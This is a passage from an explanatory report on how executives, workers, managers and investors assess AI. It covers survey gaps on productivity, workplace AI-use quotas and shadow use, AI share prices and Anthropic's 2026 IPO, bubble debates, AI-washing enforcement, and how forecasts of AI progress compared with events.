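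0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5

and a few negative answers bring it down to 1.4. The forecast therefore comes from about a third of firms.

Executives have a decent record of forecasting their own firms' sales and hiring. In one of the panels, firms whose executives expected sales growth 10 percentage points higher than at other firms grew about 5 points more. Their forecasts are informative but exaggerate the differences between firms. Executives have no such record for AI, and their expectations are changing quickly. In the spring of 2025, British executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.8 percent over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4 percent.

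Employees may be more hopeful about jobs because they can't see what executives are planning. British executives who expected cuts said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which current staff may hardly notice. The employees' answers also resemble the gap between what people expect for themselves and for society. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, yet these employees expected their own employer to grow.

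The two surveys measured different things, so their results are compatible. Executives in Asana's survey were more positive than workers, whereas American employees reported more benefit from AI over the past three years than executives did. Asana's score covers how ready an organisation is to use AI, including training and how well AI fits into everyday work. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales and staff numbers. An executive can be proud of the firm's AI plans but see no effect in its accounts, and a worker can save an hour a week but still think the firm handles AI badly.

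### A few workers save most of the hours

Between June and August 2026, Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 American adults, 20,275 of whom worked. They found that 55 percent of the workers did not use AI for work even once a month, including 10 percent who had tried it only once or twice. Nine percent of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

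Northeastern's sample was large but opt-in, and its most enthusiastic users may have overstated their savings. The 9 percent in its eight-hour group make up a fifth of those who use AI at least monthly (9 ÷ 45 = 0.20). The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports smaller savings among people who had used AI at work in the past week. A quarter of them said it had saved them less than an hour, 31 percent said one to two hours, 15 percent said three to four hours, and 15 percent said more than four. People who used AI last week should on average be heavier users than people who use it at least monthly, so Northeastern's eight-hour group is probably too large, though savings are still uneven in the Census Bureau's data.

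Most firms can be using AI even when most workers aren't. If ten firms have ten workers each and one person in every firm uses a chatbot, all of the firms use AI but only 10 percent of the workers do. Large firms are also more likely to have at least one user. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found workers using AI for their tasks in 23 percent of American firms, but those firms employed 41 percent of the workforce. An executive can therefore correctly say that the company uses AI while a worker there correctly says that she doesn't.

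Senior people report saving the most time with AI. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), 60 percent of leaders who regularly used AI reported saving at least eight hours a week, compared with 52 percent of managers and 42 percent of frontline office staff. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, and these shares are far higher than those Northeastern or the Census Bureau found. The difference between ranks is more believable than the hours, because Lazer and colleagues also found that savings rise with seniority.

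### Possible reasons for the gap

Executives may think better of AI because it suits their work. Kemp found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing. Those tasks take up much of the day in many senior jobs but little of it in a kitchen or on a hospital ward. In Northeastern's survey, 74 percent of workers in information and technology said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26 percent in health care and social assistance and 20 percent in hospitality and service jobs.

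Lazer and colleagues' figures for education help to separate using AI from benefiting from it.

| Education | Use AI for work at least monthly | Save at least an hour a week | Share of users who save at least an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 74% | 59% | 80% |
| High school | 30% | 20% | 67% |

The gap in savings is 39 points among all workers but only 13 among those who use AI. Most of the gap therefore comes from whether people use AI at work, which depends heavily on their job.

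Senior people save more time with AI because they do different tasks, but this explains executives' higher productivity forecasts less well. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, American executives used AI for an average of 1.7 hours a week and employees for 1.8. So the executives' higher forecasts can't come from using AI more, although they may get more out of each hour.

Distance from everyday work may matter too. Executives may see how many staff use a new AI assistant, while the staff see the mistakes that someone has to fix. *Context Collapse*, a 2026 study of barriers to AI in the workplace, cites reports that employees find it harder to work with documents their colleagues produced with AI. Asana's results fit this explanation, since the gap between executives and workers was about twice as wide in large organisations, where executives are further from daily work. Large organisations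 were also more likely than smaller ones to say they used AI throughout the business (50 percent against 42), but they scored lower on how well they used it (61.7 against 64.9).

Nearly nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had produced no results, which is hard to explain if flattering reports were misleading them. Many of those executives were finance chiefs, who see the sales figures. A worker notices at once that a report took an hour less, but the saving appears in sales per employee only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow at most firms and consisted mostly of subscriptions. They think revenue is lagging behind the gains. Executives and workers could both be reporting accurately on the part of the business they can see.

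Executives may also adopt AI because they fear falling behind their rivals. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 75 percent of firms expected to use AI over the next three years, and 60 percent expected it to have no effect on productivity, so at least 35 percent must have expected both. Fear of rivals could explain that, as could a board that keeps asking about AI plans. But a firm might also buy a cheap chatbot subscription because its staff like it. The researchers asked about AI's use and effects, not about firms' motives, so their data can't show how much rivals and boards matter.

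Employers gain when staff do the same work in less time, but the staff may get extra work or lose their jobs. In Northeastern's survey, 22 percent of workers with limited experience who usually followed instructions expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with 9 percent of those who set their organisation's strategy. Where almost everyone at a workplace used AI, 66 percent of workers said their employer had expected more from them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. Demanding employers may be quicker to adopt AI, but workers who see both changes together have reason to doubt that they will keep the time AI saves.

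The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the most worried workers were those who had handed some of their tasks to AI but gained little productivity from it. The workers with the largest gains were more optimistic about keeping their jobs. These optimists made up 6 percent of the sample, and 14 percent of them said they had become more likely to ask for a raise, which is less than 1 percent of everyone surveyed.

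Fear of losing their jobs to AI best explains the views of junior staff. It doesn't explain the views of the average American employee well, because that employee expects AI to add jobs at their own firm. Workers' lower ratings of their employers in Asana's survey are more likely to reflect problems with training and unsuitable tools than a general fear of dismissal.

### Managers shown good and bad news about AI

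Managers stand between the executives who buy AI tools and the workers who use them, and can promote a tool or quietly let it fall out of use. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) tested how evidence about AI affects managers' plans. In November 2025 they recruited 1,995 managers, each supervising at least one employee, from the opt-in panel Prolific. About half were in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Most already liked AI, and about 70 percent expected their team's use to grow over the coming year. Fewer than 3 percent expected it to shrink.

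The researchers randomly assigned each manager to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. Forty percent saw neutral facts about AI companies and their products. Thirty percent saw a summary of research on productivity, including Noy and Zhang's experiment. The other 30 percent saw evidence about which jobs AI could take over and how it was already affecting employment.

The managers then said how likely they were to start, expand, slow or stop using AI in their teams, whether they would argue for more or less of it, and whether they expected to hire or cut staff. Merritt and colleagues combined the answers into four scores and compared each group with the managers who had seen the neutral video. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary between managers.

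| Score | Productivity video | Job-loss video |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt or expand AI | Close to zero | −0.40 |
| Willingness to argue for AI | Close to zero | −0.44 |
| Hiring plans | Close to zero | About −0.2 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring | Close to zero | Close to zero |

A drop of 0.4 means that about two in three managers who saw the job-loss video scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. That is a large effect for a two-minute video. The productivity video had no meaningful effect on average, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2.

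Most of the managers probably already knew that AI could save time, so they had little to learn from the productivity video. It raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams rarely used AI, but had no effect among those whose teams used it often. This resembles the Danish experiment, in which experts' estimates of time savings barely changed whether workers used ChatGPT.

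Managers who saw the job-loss video planned for less AI as well as fewer people. If they saw AI mainly as a way to replace staff, evidence that it can do so should have made them plan for more of it. Plans for AI fell most among managers who had been expecting to hire. Hiring plans at first appeared to fall mostly in the United States, but the difference between the countries largely disappeared when the researchers adjusted for managers' circumstances and earlier plans.

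Merritt and colleagues also found that managers saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI after the job-loss video. These changes in belief statistically account for about 70 percent of the fall in adoption plans and 80 percent of the fall in willingness to argue for AI. Because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the beliefs, the changes in belief may not have caused these declines. They also explain little of the fall in hiring plans. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the video may have made managers feel generally uncertain, and uncertain managers put off decisions of every kind.

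The managers answered within minutes of watching, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were studying. Prolific's members are more comfortable with technology than most people, so managers elsewhere may know less about AI and respond more to good news about it. Even so, the experiment suggests that when executives promote AI as a way to cut staff, the managers who would have to introduce it may become less willing to do so.

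### Requiring people to use AI

Workers use chatbots much more where employers encourage it, and some companies require a minimum amount of use. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 sales, research, technical and office staff an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant could search the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could put together a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Yet only 15 percent of the staff tried it in the first month.

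From April the company required everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. People who fell short received a warning, and those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2 percent of average monthly pay. By the end of April, 46 percent of staff had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59 percent had.

The researchers could read every query and see how people met the target. Many employees rushed to reach it at the end of the month. Each working day accounted for about 3 percent of the queries in the first half of the month and 7 or 8 percent in the last few days. In July, after staff complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered the target to 100.

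| Behaviour | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who sent exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who went more than 10 percent over the target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated, personal or unrelated to work | 31% | 18% |

Headquarters announced the lower target in a memo, which some branches treated as a rule and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched in July, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target until at least the end of the year, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees with different targets in the same month. Lowering the target reduced use by about 29 queries per person per month, but about 26 of those were repeated or unrelated to work, so the number of useful queries barely changed.

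Monthly sales among the more than 500 sales staff rose by 7 percent after the target fell, with a plausible range of about 1 to 13 percent. The staff may have had more time for customers or used the assistant for better purposes. Branches were not assigned their switching dates at random, but before the switch, sales and queries had followed similar trends in branches that switched and those that didn't. The sales figures came from only eight branches, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

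The study does not show whether a target is better than none, because every branch had one. The requirement probably persuaded many people to try the assistant, since use tripled in the month after it began. But the company's usage figures overstated how much AI was helping. An executive who saw only the number of queries would have thought the target of 200 worked better than the target of 100, even though the lower target led to more sales.

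### Using AI without the employer

Many workers don't wait for their employer to introduce AI. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of about 9,800 German employees from the second half of 2024, weighted to represent the German workforce. Sixty-four percent used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced the tool they relied on most. The rest, about 43 percent of all employees (0.64 × 2/3), mainly used a tool they had found for themselves.

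Using such a tool doesn't necessarily break a rule, because the employer may know and not object. But company surveys can miss it. Arntz and colleagues cite surveys in which only 10 to 27 percent of German firms reported using AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers in American firms can use AI at firms that haven't adopted it, and that firms can adopt AI without their workers using it.

In Asana's survey, 72 percent of executives and about half of workers said staff used AI tools that the organisation had not formally approved. Since 61 percent of executives also said leaders had full visibility into AI use, at least 33 percent must have said both (61 + 72 − 100 = 33). Some of them may know about the unapproved tools and tolerate them, while others may overestimate how much AI use they can see.

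Workers also have reasons to hide their use of AI. A worker who reports that a task now takes half as long may be given twice as many tasks. The remark in the title of *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how people learn to use AI at work, suggests that hiding AI use can also be taken as a sign of skill. If workers hide what they do, executives will underestimate both the benefits of AI and its risks, such as customer records ending up in a public chatbot.

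### Where top-down and worker-led adoption work better

General-purpose tools spread quickly when workers adopt them on their own, because a free chatbot needs no budget or approval and workers know which of their tasks might suit it. In the German survey, more than 80 percent of AI users used tools that handle text, whether or not their employer had introduced their main tool. But only 23 percent of those who had chosen their main tool themselves worked with AI often or always, compared with 45 percent of those whose main tool came from their employer.

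Employers are better placed than workers to introduce AI tools that are expensive, carry legal risks or need company data. About half of the German users whose employer provided a tool used AI for diagnosis or analysis, compared with about 30 percent of other users. Noy and Zhang's participants often said ChatGPT was no use in their real jobs because it lacked information about their customers or products, which only an employer can safely provide.

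Among American workers who use AI, 83 percent of those formally trained by their employer save at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of those without such training, according to Lazer and colleagues. Arntz and colleagues found that people using an employer's tool received more training and reported larger productivity gains than other AI users in similar jobs and industries. BCG (2026) reports that a clear strategy raises AI's impact by 25 percentage points, while better tools raise it by only 5, although BCG sells strategy advice.

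None of this proves that an employer's involvement makes AI more useful. Employers probably introduce tools and training where they expect the greatest benefit, and workers who report gains may have been the ones who asked for them. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also found more AI use in firms with certain management practices, and well-run firms may get more out of any tool.

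Company-wide adoption of AI and workers' own use of it may also affect jobs differently. Only 2 percent of the firms in Bonney and colleagues' study had cut staff because of AI. Firms that had built AI into business functions or invested in it as part of their operations were more likely to have reduced employment. After accounting for this, the study found no association between workers' own use of AI for their tasks and job cuts. An executive looking for savings may therefore prefer company-wide adoption, while a worker who welcomes AI and already uses a chatbot may still oppose it.

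## How do investors decide about AI, and how does that differ from a user's decision?

A worker who pays for a chatbot buys help this month and can cancel next month if it disappoints, while an investor in the company that makes it buys a share of its earnings over many years. Claims about what AI will do in ten years hardly matter to the worker, but they may account for most of the share price.

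An example with invented numbers shows how differently the two decisions work. A tool saves its user one hour a week, which she values at $25. Over a month that comes to

$25 × 52 ÷ 12 ≈ $108

and the tool costs $20 a month, so she gains $88. She has plenty of room for error, because the tool only has to save her about 11 minutes a week to cover the fee.

An investor puts $1,000 into the company that makes the tool. There is a 10 percent chance that the company will come to dominate its market and make the stake worth thirty times as much, and a 90 percent chance that the investor will lose everything. The average result, if the investor could make the same bet many times, is

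0.10 × $30,000 + 0.90 × $0 = $3,000

or three times the stake, although the company's promise fails nine times in ten. The user would be foolish to accept those odds. A 10 percent chance that the tool works would be worth $10.80 a month to her, about half the fee, because she can never gain more than the hour it saves.

Small changes in belief therefore matter much more to the investor. The bet breaks even if the chance of success is 1 in 30, or about 3 percent. Hype that raises the investor's estimate from 2 to 10 percent makes the bet look very good instead of bad. Years may pass before anyone learns which estimate was right. Investors can protect themselves by making many such bets, but this works less well if all the companies depend on the same AI boom and fail together.

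Investors can also sell before anyone has tested whether the technology works as promised. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced may still buy it, expecting another buyer to pay more next month.

### How share prices respond to AI news

A 2023 study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang found that after ChatGPT's launch, shares in firms whose work AI was most able to do rose by about 5 percent relative to shares in the least exposed firms. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked for a similar pattern over a longer period. They measured how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. They calculated that growth using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 language models.

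The fifth of companies most closely tied to AI use had weekly share returns 0.6 percentage points higher than the least closely tied fifth. Over the five days around a new model release from a leading AI company, the difference was 1.7 percent. It fell to 0.9 percent after the researchers adjusted for other known patterns in share prices, making chance a more plausible explanation. The weekly gap was still 0.34 points excluding weeks with major releases, so investors were not reacting only to announcements.

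A gap of 0.6 percentage points a week compounds to about 37 percent a year (1.00604⁵² ≈ 1.37), which could hardly last. During these two years, investors were probably changing their minds about which companies AI would help or harm. Borri and colleagues consider this explanation possible.

The results also suggest that investors were responding to more than publicity. The weekly gap was 0.45 points when based on AI use by established paying customers and 0.19 points when based on use by new users. Adjusting for Google searches for AI didn't shrink the gap. But OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more expert than most.

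AI news can also push share prices down. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices around several AI news events and found the clearest reaction on 24 February 2026. Prices fell most at firms whose revenue AI threatened most directly. Trading roughly doubled both at these firms and at the comparison firms, so investors paid attention to many companies but lowered their valuations of only some. The analysis is exploratory, but its result fits Borri and colleagues' finding that investors distinguish between companies.

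### What fund managers said in 2026

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. In November 2025, a record 63 percent called global shares overvalued and 53 percent said AI shares were in a bubble, according to *Investor Demand*. The 2026 surveys found that managers were more worried but also buying more.

In June, 56 percent of managers thought AI shares were in a boom and 21 percent thought they had reached euphoria, the stage at which valuations become extreme. Only 9 percent believed share prices already fully reflected AI's benefits, as Bu reports in *Cold at the Top?*. By October, 45 percent expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42 percent did not, according to JRJ's *BofA Survey Sounds a "Crowding Alarm"* (2026).

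In the surveys, managers also name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. From April to June, the share naming an AI bubble rose from 5 to 28 percent, while the share naming geopolitical conflict fell from 44 to 12 percent. Each manager picks one risk, so part of the increase came from less worry about conflict. In November the share naming an AI bubble was 34 percent, and EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) points out that such answers do not establish that a bubble exists.

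In August, fund managers again named an AI bubble as their top tail risk, yet they held more in shares than at any time since November 2021, according to Xu in *BofA Global Fund Manager Survey*. A manager who sells too early earns less than competitors while prices keep rising, and may lose clients as a result. Executives who adopt AI because they fear falling behind rivals are in a similar position.

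The net share of fund managers holding extra technology stocks then fell from 37 percent in October to 12 percent in November, according to HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). (The net share is the percentage holding more than their benchmark recommends, minus the percentage holding less.) The surveys had only 161 and 169 respondents, but random samples of that size would rarely differ by more than about 21 points by chance alone. In the November survey, a record net 38 percent said companies were investing too much, according to Al Bayan's *Bank of America: Biggest Cut in Funds' Bets on Technology Shares* (2026). Public opinion moves far more slowly, and Americans' concern about AI in Pew's yearly question has barely changed since 2023.

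In September 2026, 83 percent of finance chiefs called US stocks overvalued even as they grew more optimistic about their own companies (Estrada 2026, *83% of CFOs say U.S. stocks are overvalued*). Ordinary Americans likewise expect AI to be better for them than for the country.

### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, in November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

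Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut*, reports that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion at its early peak of $111.50 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares. The table uses that share count to estimate the company's value at each price.

| Time | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
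| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| About 30 minutes later | about $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Second day, 20 November | around $86 | $1.55 trillion |
| 24 November | below $83 | under $1.5 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the first-day prices. Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026) gives the price on 20 November, and Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reports the fall four days later. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price.

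Anthropic lost about $260 billion in value in the first half hour of trading, far too little time for its models, prices or number of users to change much. Even the Super Bowl advertisement raised Claude's daily users by only an estimated 11 percent. The share price moved because investors disagreed about the company's future earnings.

Other factors made the swings larger. At $83 a share, $81.3 billion buys about 0.98 billion shares, roughly 5 percent of the company, so trading in a small part of the stock set the value of the whole company. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the same exchange, fell 2.3 percent on the first day. The offer price was only an estimate of what the public would pay, and an analyst quoted by Dina called the later fall "the real price discovery".

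Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for ordinary investors. Some of them may use Claude, which could help them judge whether it is good, but not whether $111.50 was a good price for a share. Someone who bought at that price and sold below $83 on 24 November lost more than a quarter of the money, even if Claude worked perfectly all week.

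### Are AI shares in a bubble?

In a bubble, prices rise far above what companies' future earnings can justify, often because buyers expect to sell to someone else for more. In November 2026, Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, put the chance of an AI bubble in US shares at 70 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). He looks for four signs: overvalued shares, beliefs typical of a bubble, new money flowing in, and companies selling large amounts of new stock.

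In January the share sales were missing. Over the year to 12 November, US companies issued $2.4 trillion more stock than they bought back. SpaceX, a rocket company that has also invested heavily in AI, accounts for $2.2 trillion of this because Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value. Without SpaceX, the figure is $192 billion.

Lamont treats executives as well-informed investors, so their share sales may mean that they think prices are too high. They may also just need money to build data centres. His figures give some support to the second explanation. The seven technology giants known as the Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, so the rest of the market, leaving out SpaceX, must have bought back more stock than it sold:

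$192 billion − $276 billion = −$84 billion

Selling was therefore concentrated among companies that spend heavily on AI. Meta, for example, announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion in equity to fund its AI spending. But a bubble confined to AI shares would produce the same pattern, and Lamont thinks both explanations could be true. He doesn't consider the market "absurdly overvalued".

Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, sees no bubble in valuations but suspects there may be one in earnings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*). A share can look reasonably priced relative to current earnings even if those earnings depend on other companies' AI spending. For example, if a hypothetical chip company's shares cost $200 and it earns $10 a share, the price is 20 times earnings. If its customers cut their orders and earnings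 halve, the same price is 40 times earnings. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months.

Optimists point to how fast AI companies are growing. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. Al Bayan reported that Goldman Sachs analysts expected the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to rise by 17 percent over the following year, and that Morgan Stanley's team thought the AI spending boom could make 2027 a good year for taking risks. Borri and colleagues found that share prices followed heavy paid use more closely than casual use, which also supports the optimists.

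Rapid growth doesn't settle the question, because investors have already paid for a lot of it. Tangermann reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025. If investors eventually value the company at 25 times its yearly profit (an assumed ratio), it would need to earn

$1.5 trillion ÷ 25 = $60 billion

a year just to be worth its offer price. Optimists and pessimists can agree that AI revenue is growing quickly and still disagree about whether profits on that scale will follow.

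### Misleading shareholders about AI

High prices for AI shares give companies a reason to exaggerate their use of AI. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found that the number of companies on China's mainland stock exchanges mentioning AI in financial reports and investor briefings surged after ChatGPT's release. Some had real plans to use AI, so the surge doesn't show how many were AI-washing.

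The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In 2025 it charged Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, with making misleading statements about its AI voice assistant for drive-throughs, a case cited in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). Presto had said the assistant removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in on most orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but did not fine it.

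In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misled clients about their use of AI. Cases involving private start-ups can be more serious. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, when overseas workers were allegedly making them by hand.

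Regulators could check these claims, as the FTC did in its cases. Forecasts are much harder to challenge. A company that predicts huge profits in 2035 may be wrong without having lied, and a 1995 American law protects many listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, though not over forecasts made in an IPO. So regulators can act most easily on claims about the present, although investors depend more on forecasts.

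### How investors' money reaches users

Investors pay for part of what users get. When a company spends more than it earns, shareholders or lenders cover the difference, and some of their money may keep prices low or pay for free versions. Anthropic's $42 billion loss doesn't measure this subsidy, because AI companies also spend heavily on developing future models.

Suppose it costs a company $30 a month to serve a customer who pays $20 (invented figures). If investors stop covering the difference and the price rises to $30, the user who saves an hour a week, worth about $108 a month, still gains $78. Someone who saves 12 minutes a week, worth about $22 a month, would keep the tool at $20 but cancel at $30. Figures for AI use may therefore overstate how many people would pay the full cost.

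Investors' money can also pay for advertising. Anthropic bought its Super Bowl advertisement in the year after that loss, when it was still a private company. OpenAI decided to show advertisements in ChatGPT, which gives it another way to fund free use but takes up users' attention.

Shareholders may also push companies to add AI that customers don't want. People on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter pay in advance for a product but receive no share of the profits, so their decisions are closer to a customer's than to a shareholder's. Wang (2026) found in *How to Disclose?* that when Kickstarter began requiring projects to disclose their use of AI, funds raised by AI projects fell by 39.8 percent and the number of backers by 23.9 percent. These figures imply that the average contribution per backer also fell by about a fifth (0.602 ÷ 0.761 ≈ 0.79).

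In Wang's follow-up experiments, people doubted the competence of creators who used AI and suspected them of AI-washing. The effect was smaller when creators explained clearly and sincerely what the AI did. A listed company could therefore gain by stressing AI to shareholders while describing only the product's features to customers.

Shareholders can also push companies to spend less. Only 16 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's November survey wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. If AI companies respond by spending less, users may face tighter limits on free versions or higher fees, even if the tools work as well as before.

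## Have the big claims about AI turned out to be exaggerated?

Investors in AI shares are paying for profits that may be years away, and many critics think the claims behind those prices are exaggerated. Whether the critics are right depends on the claim. Some claims are about what AI can do, while others are about how quickly people will adopt it, or how and when it will affect productivity and jobs. A company could be right that its model can read X-rays but wrong that hospitals will need fewer radiologists by next year.

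Hype can also turn out to be true. Someone who claimed in 2015, without evidence, that AI would solve one of the world's hardest mathematical problems by 2026 would have been right by luck. So a forecasting record shows whether claims were accurate, but not whether people had good reasons for making them.

### The critics' case

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject most of the big claims about AI outright. They define hype as talking up something that people feel they must buy or invest in early to avoid missing out. They call "AI" a marketing term because it covers at least five kinds of automation: making decisions such as who gets a loan, classifying images, recommending products, transcribing or translating, and generating text and pictures. They argue that using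 one name for all of these makes people who are impressed by a chatbot more willing to trust unrelated software that decides who receives benefits.

Their main concern is harm that is already happening. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in 2020, and Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, in 2023, after facial recognition software wrongly matched them to pictures of suspects. Bender also objects to what she calls "citations to the future", in which sellers admit a product's faults but ask people to judge it by what it will do later. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she points out that nobody buys a car that does 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will do 50.

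The argument about wrongful arrests does not depend on how capable the best AI systems are. Bender and Hanna's doubts about capability have held up less well. Bender describes a language model as a system for putting bits of words together in a way that looks like something a person might say. But according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it. A checking program accepts only steps that follow logically, so a proof that merely sounded plausible would fail. Bender and Hanna could reply that people used a tool to do this, and VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. That would be a fair point about who deserves credit, but it would not make claims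 about the tool's abilities exaggerated.

The economist Brad DeLong raises a different objection in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025). He agrees that AI is not an embryonic digital god, but calls it "definitely a something". He wants to know what it is before he tries to explain why the hype has lasted so long.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a narrower case. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet, according to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many steps separate an improvement in AI from its effects on society, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it.

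In a slide presentation in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters start using it, for example to make simple apps. People and organisations then adapt to what the technology makes possible. Each stage takes time, so a high test score is little evidence that a product is useful, and Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades.

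Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important but hard to predict, and that its social effects are harder to forecast than its technical progress. They found that a 2021 essay by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of social change. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, while few expected so many users to form relationships with AI companions.

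Very little could count against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. They call it a very weak claim and admit that many readers find it almost tautological. When interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they objected that a single product should not change anyone's mind. By the same reasoning, a spectacular proof should not either. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Better evidence against the thesis would be whole industries reorganising around AI within a few years of getting the tools.

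### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it.

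| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
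| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million reward. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7 percent. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who predicted this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

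Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI develops extremely fast, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described.

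Forecasts were low partly because people misread small numbers. Todd notes that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. A score that doubles every year from 2 percent reaches 16 percent after three years, but a forecaster who expected it to keep gaining two points a year would have predicted 8 percent.

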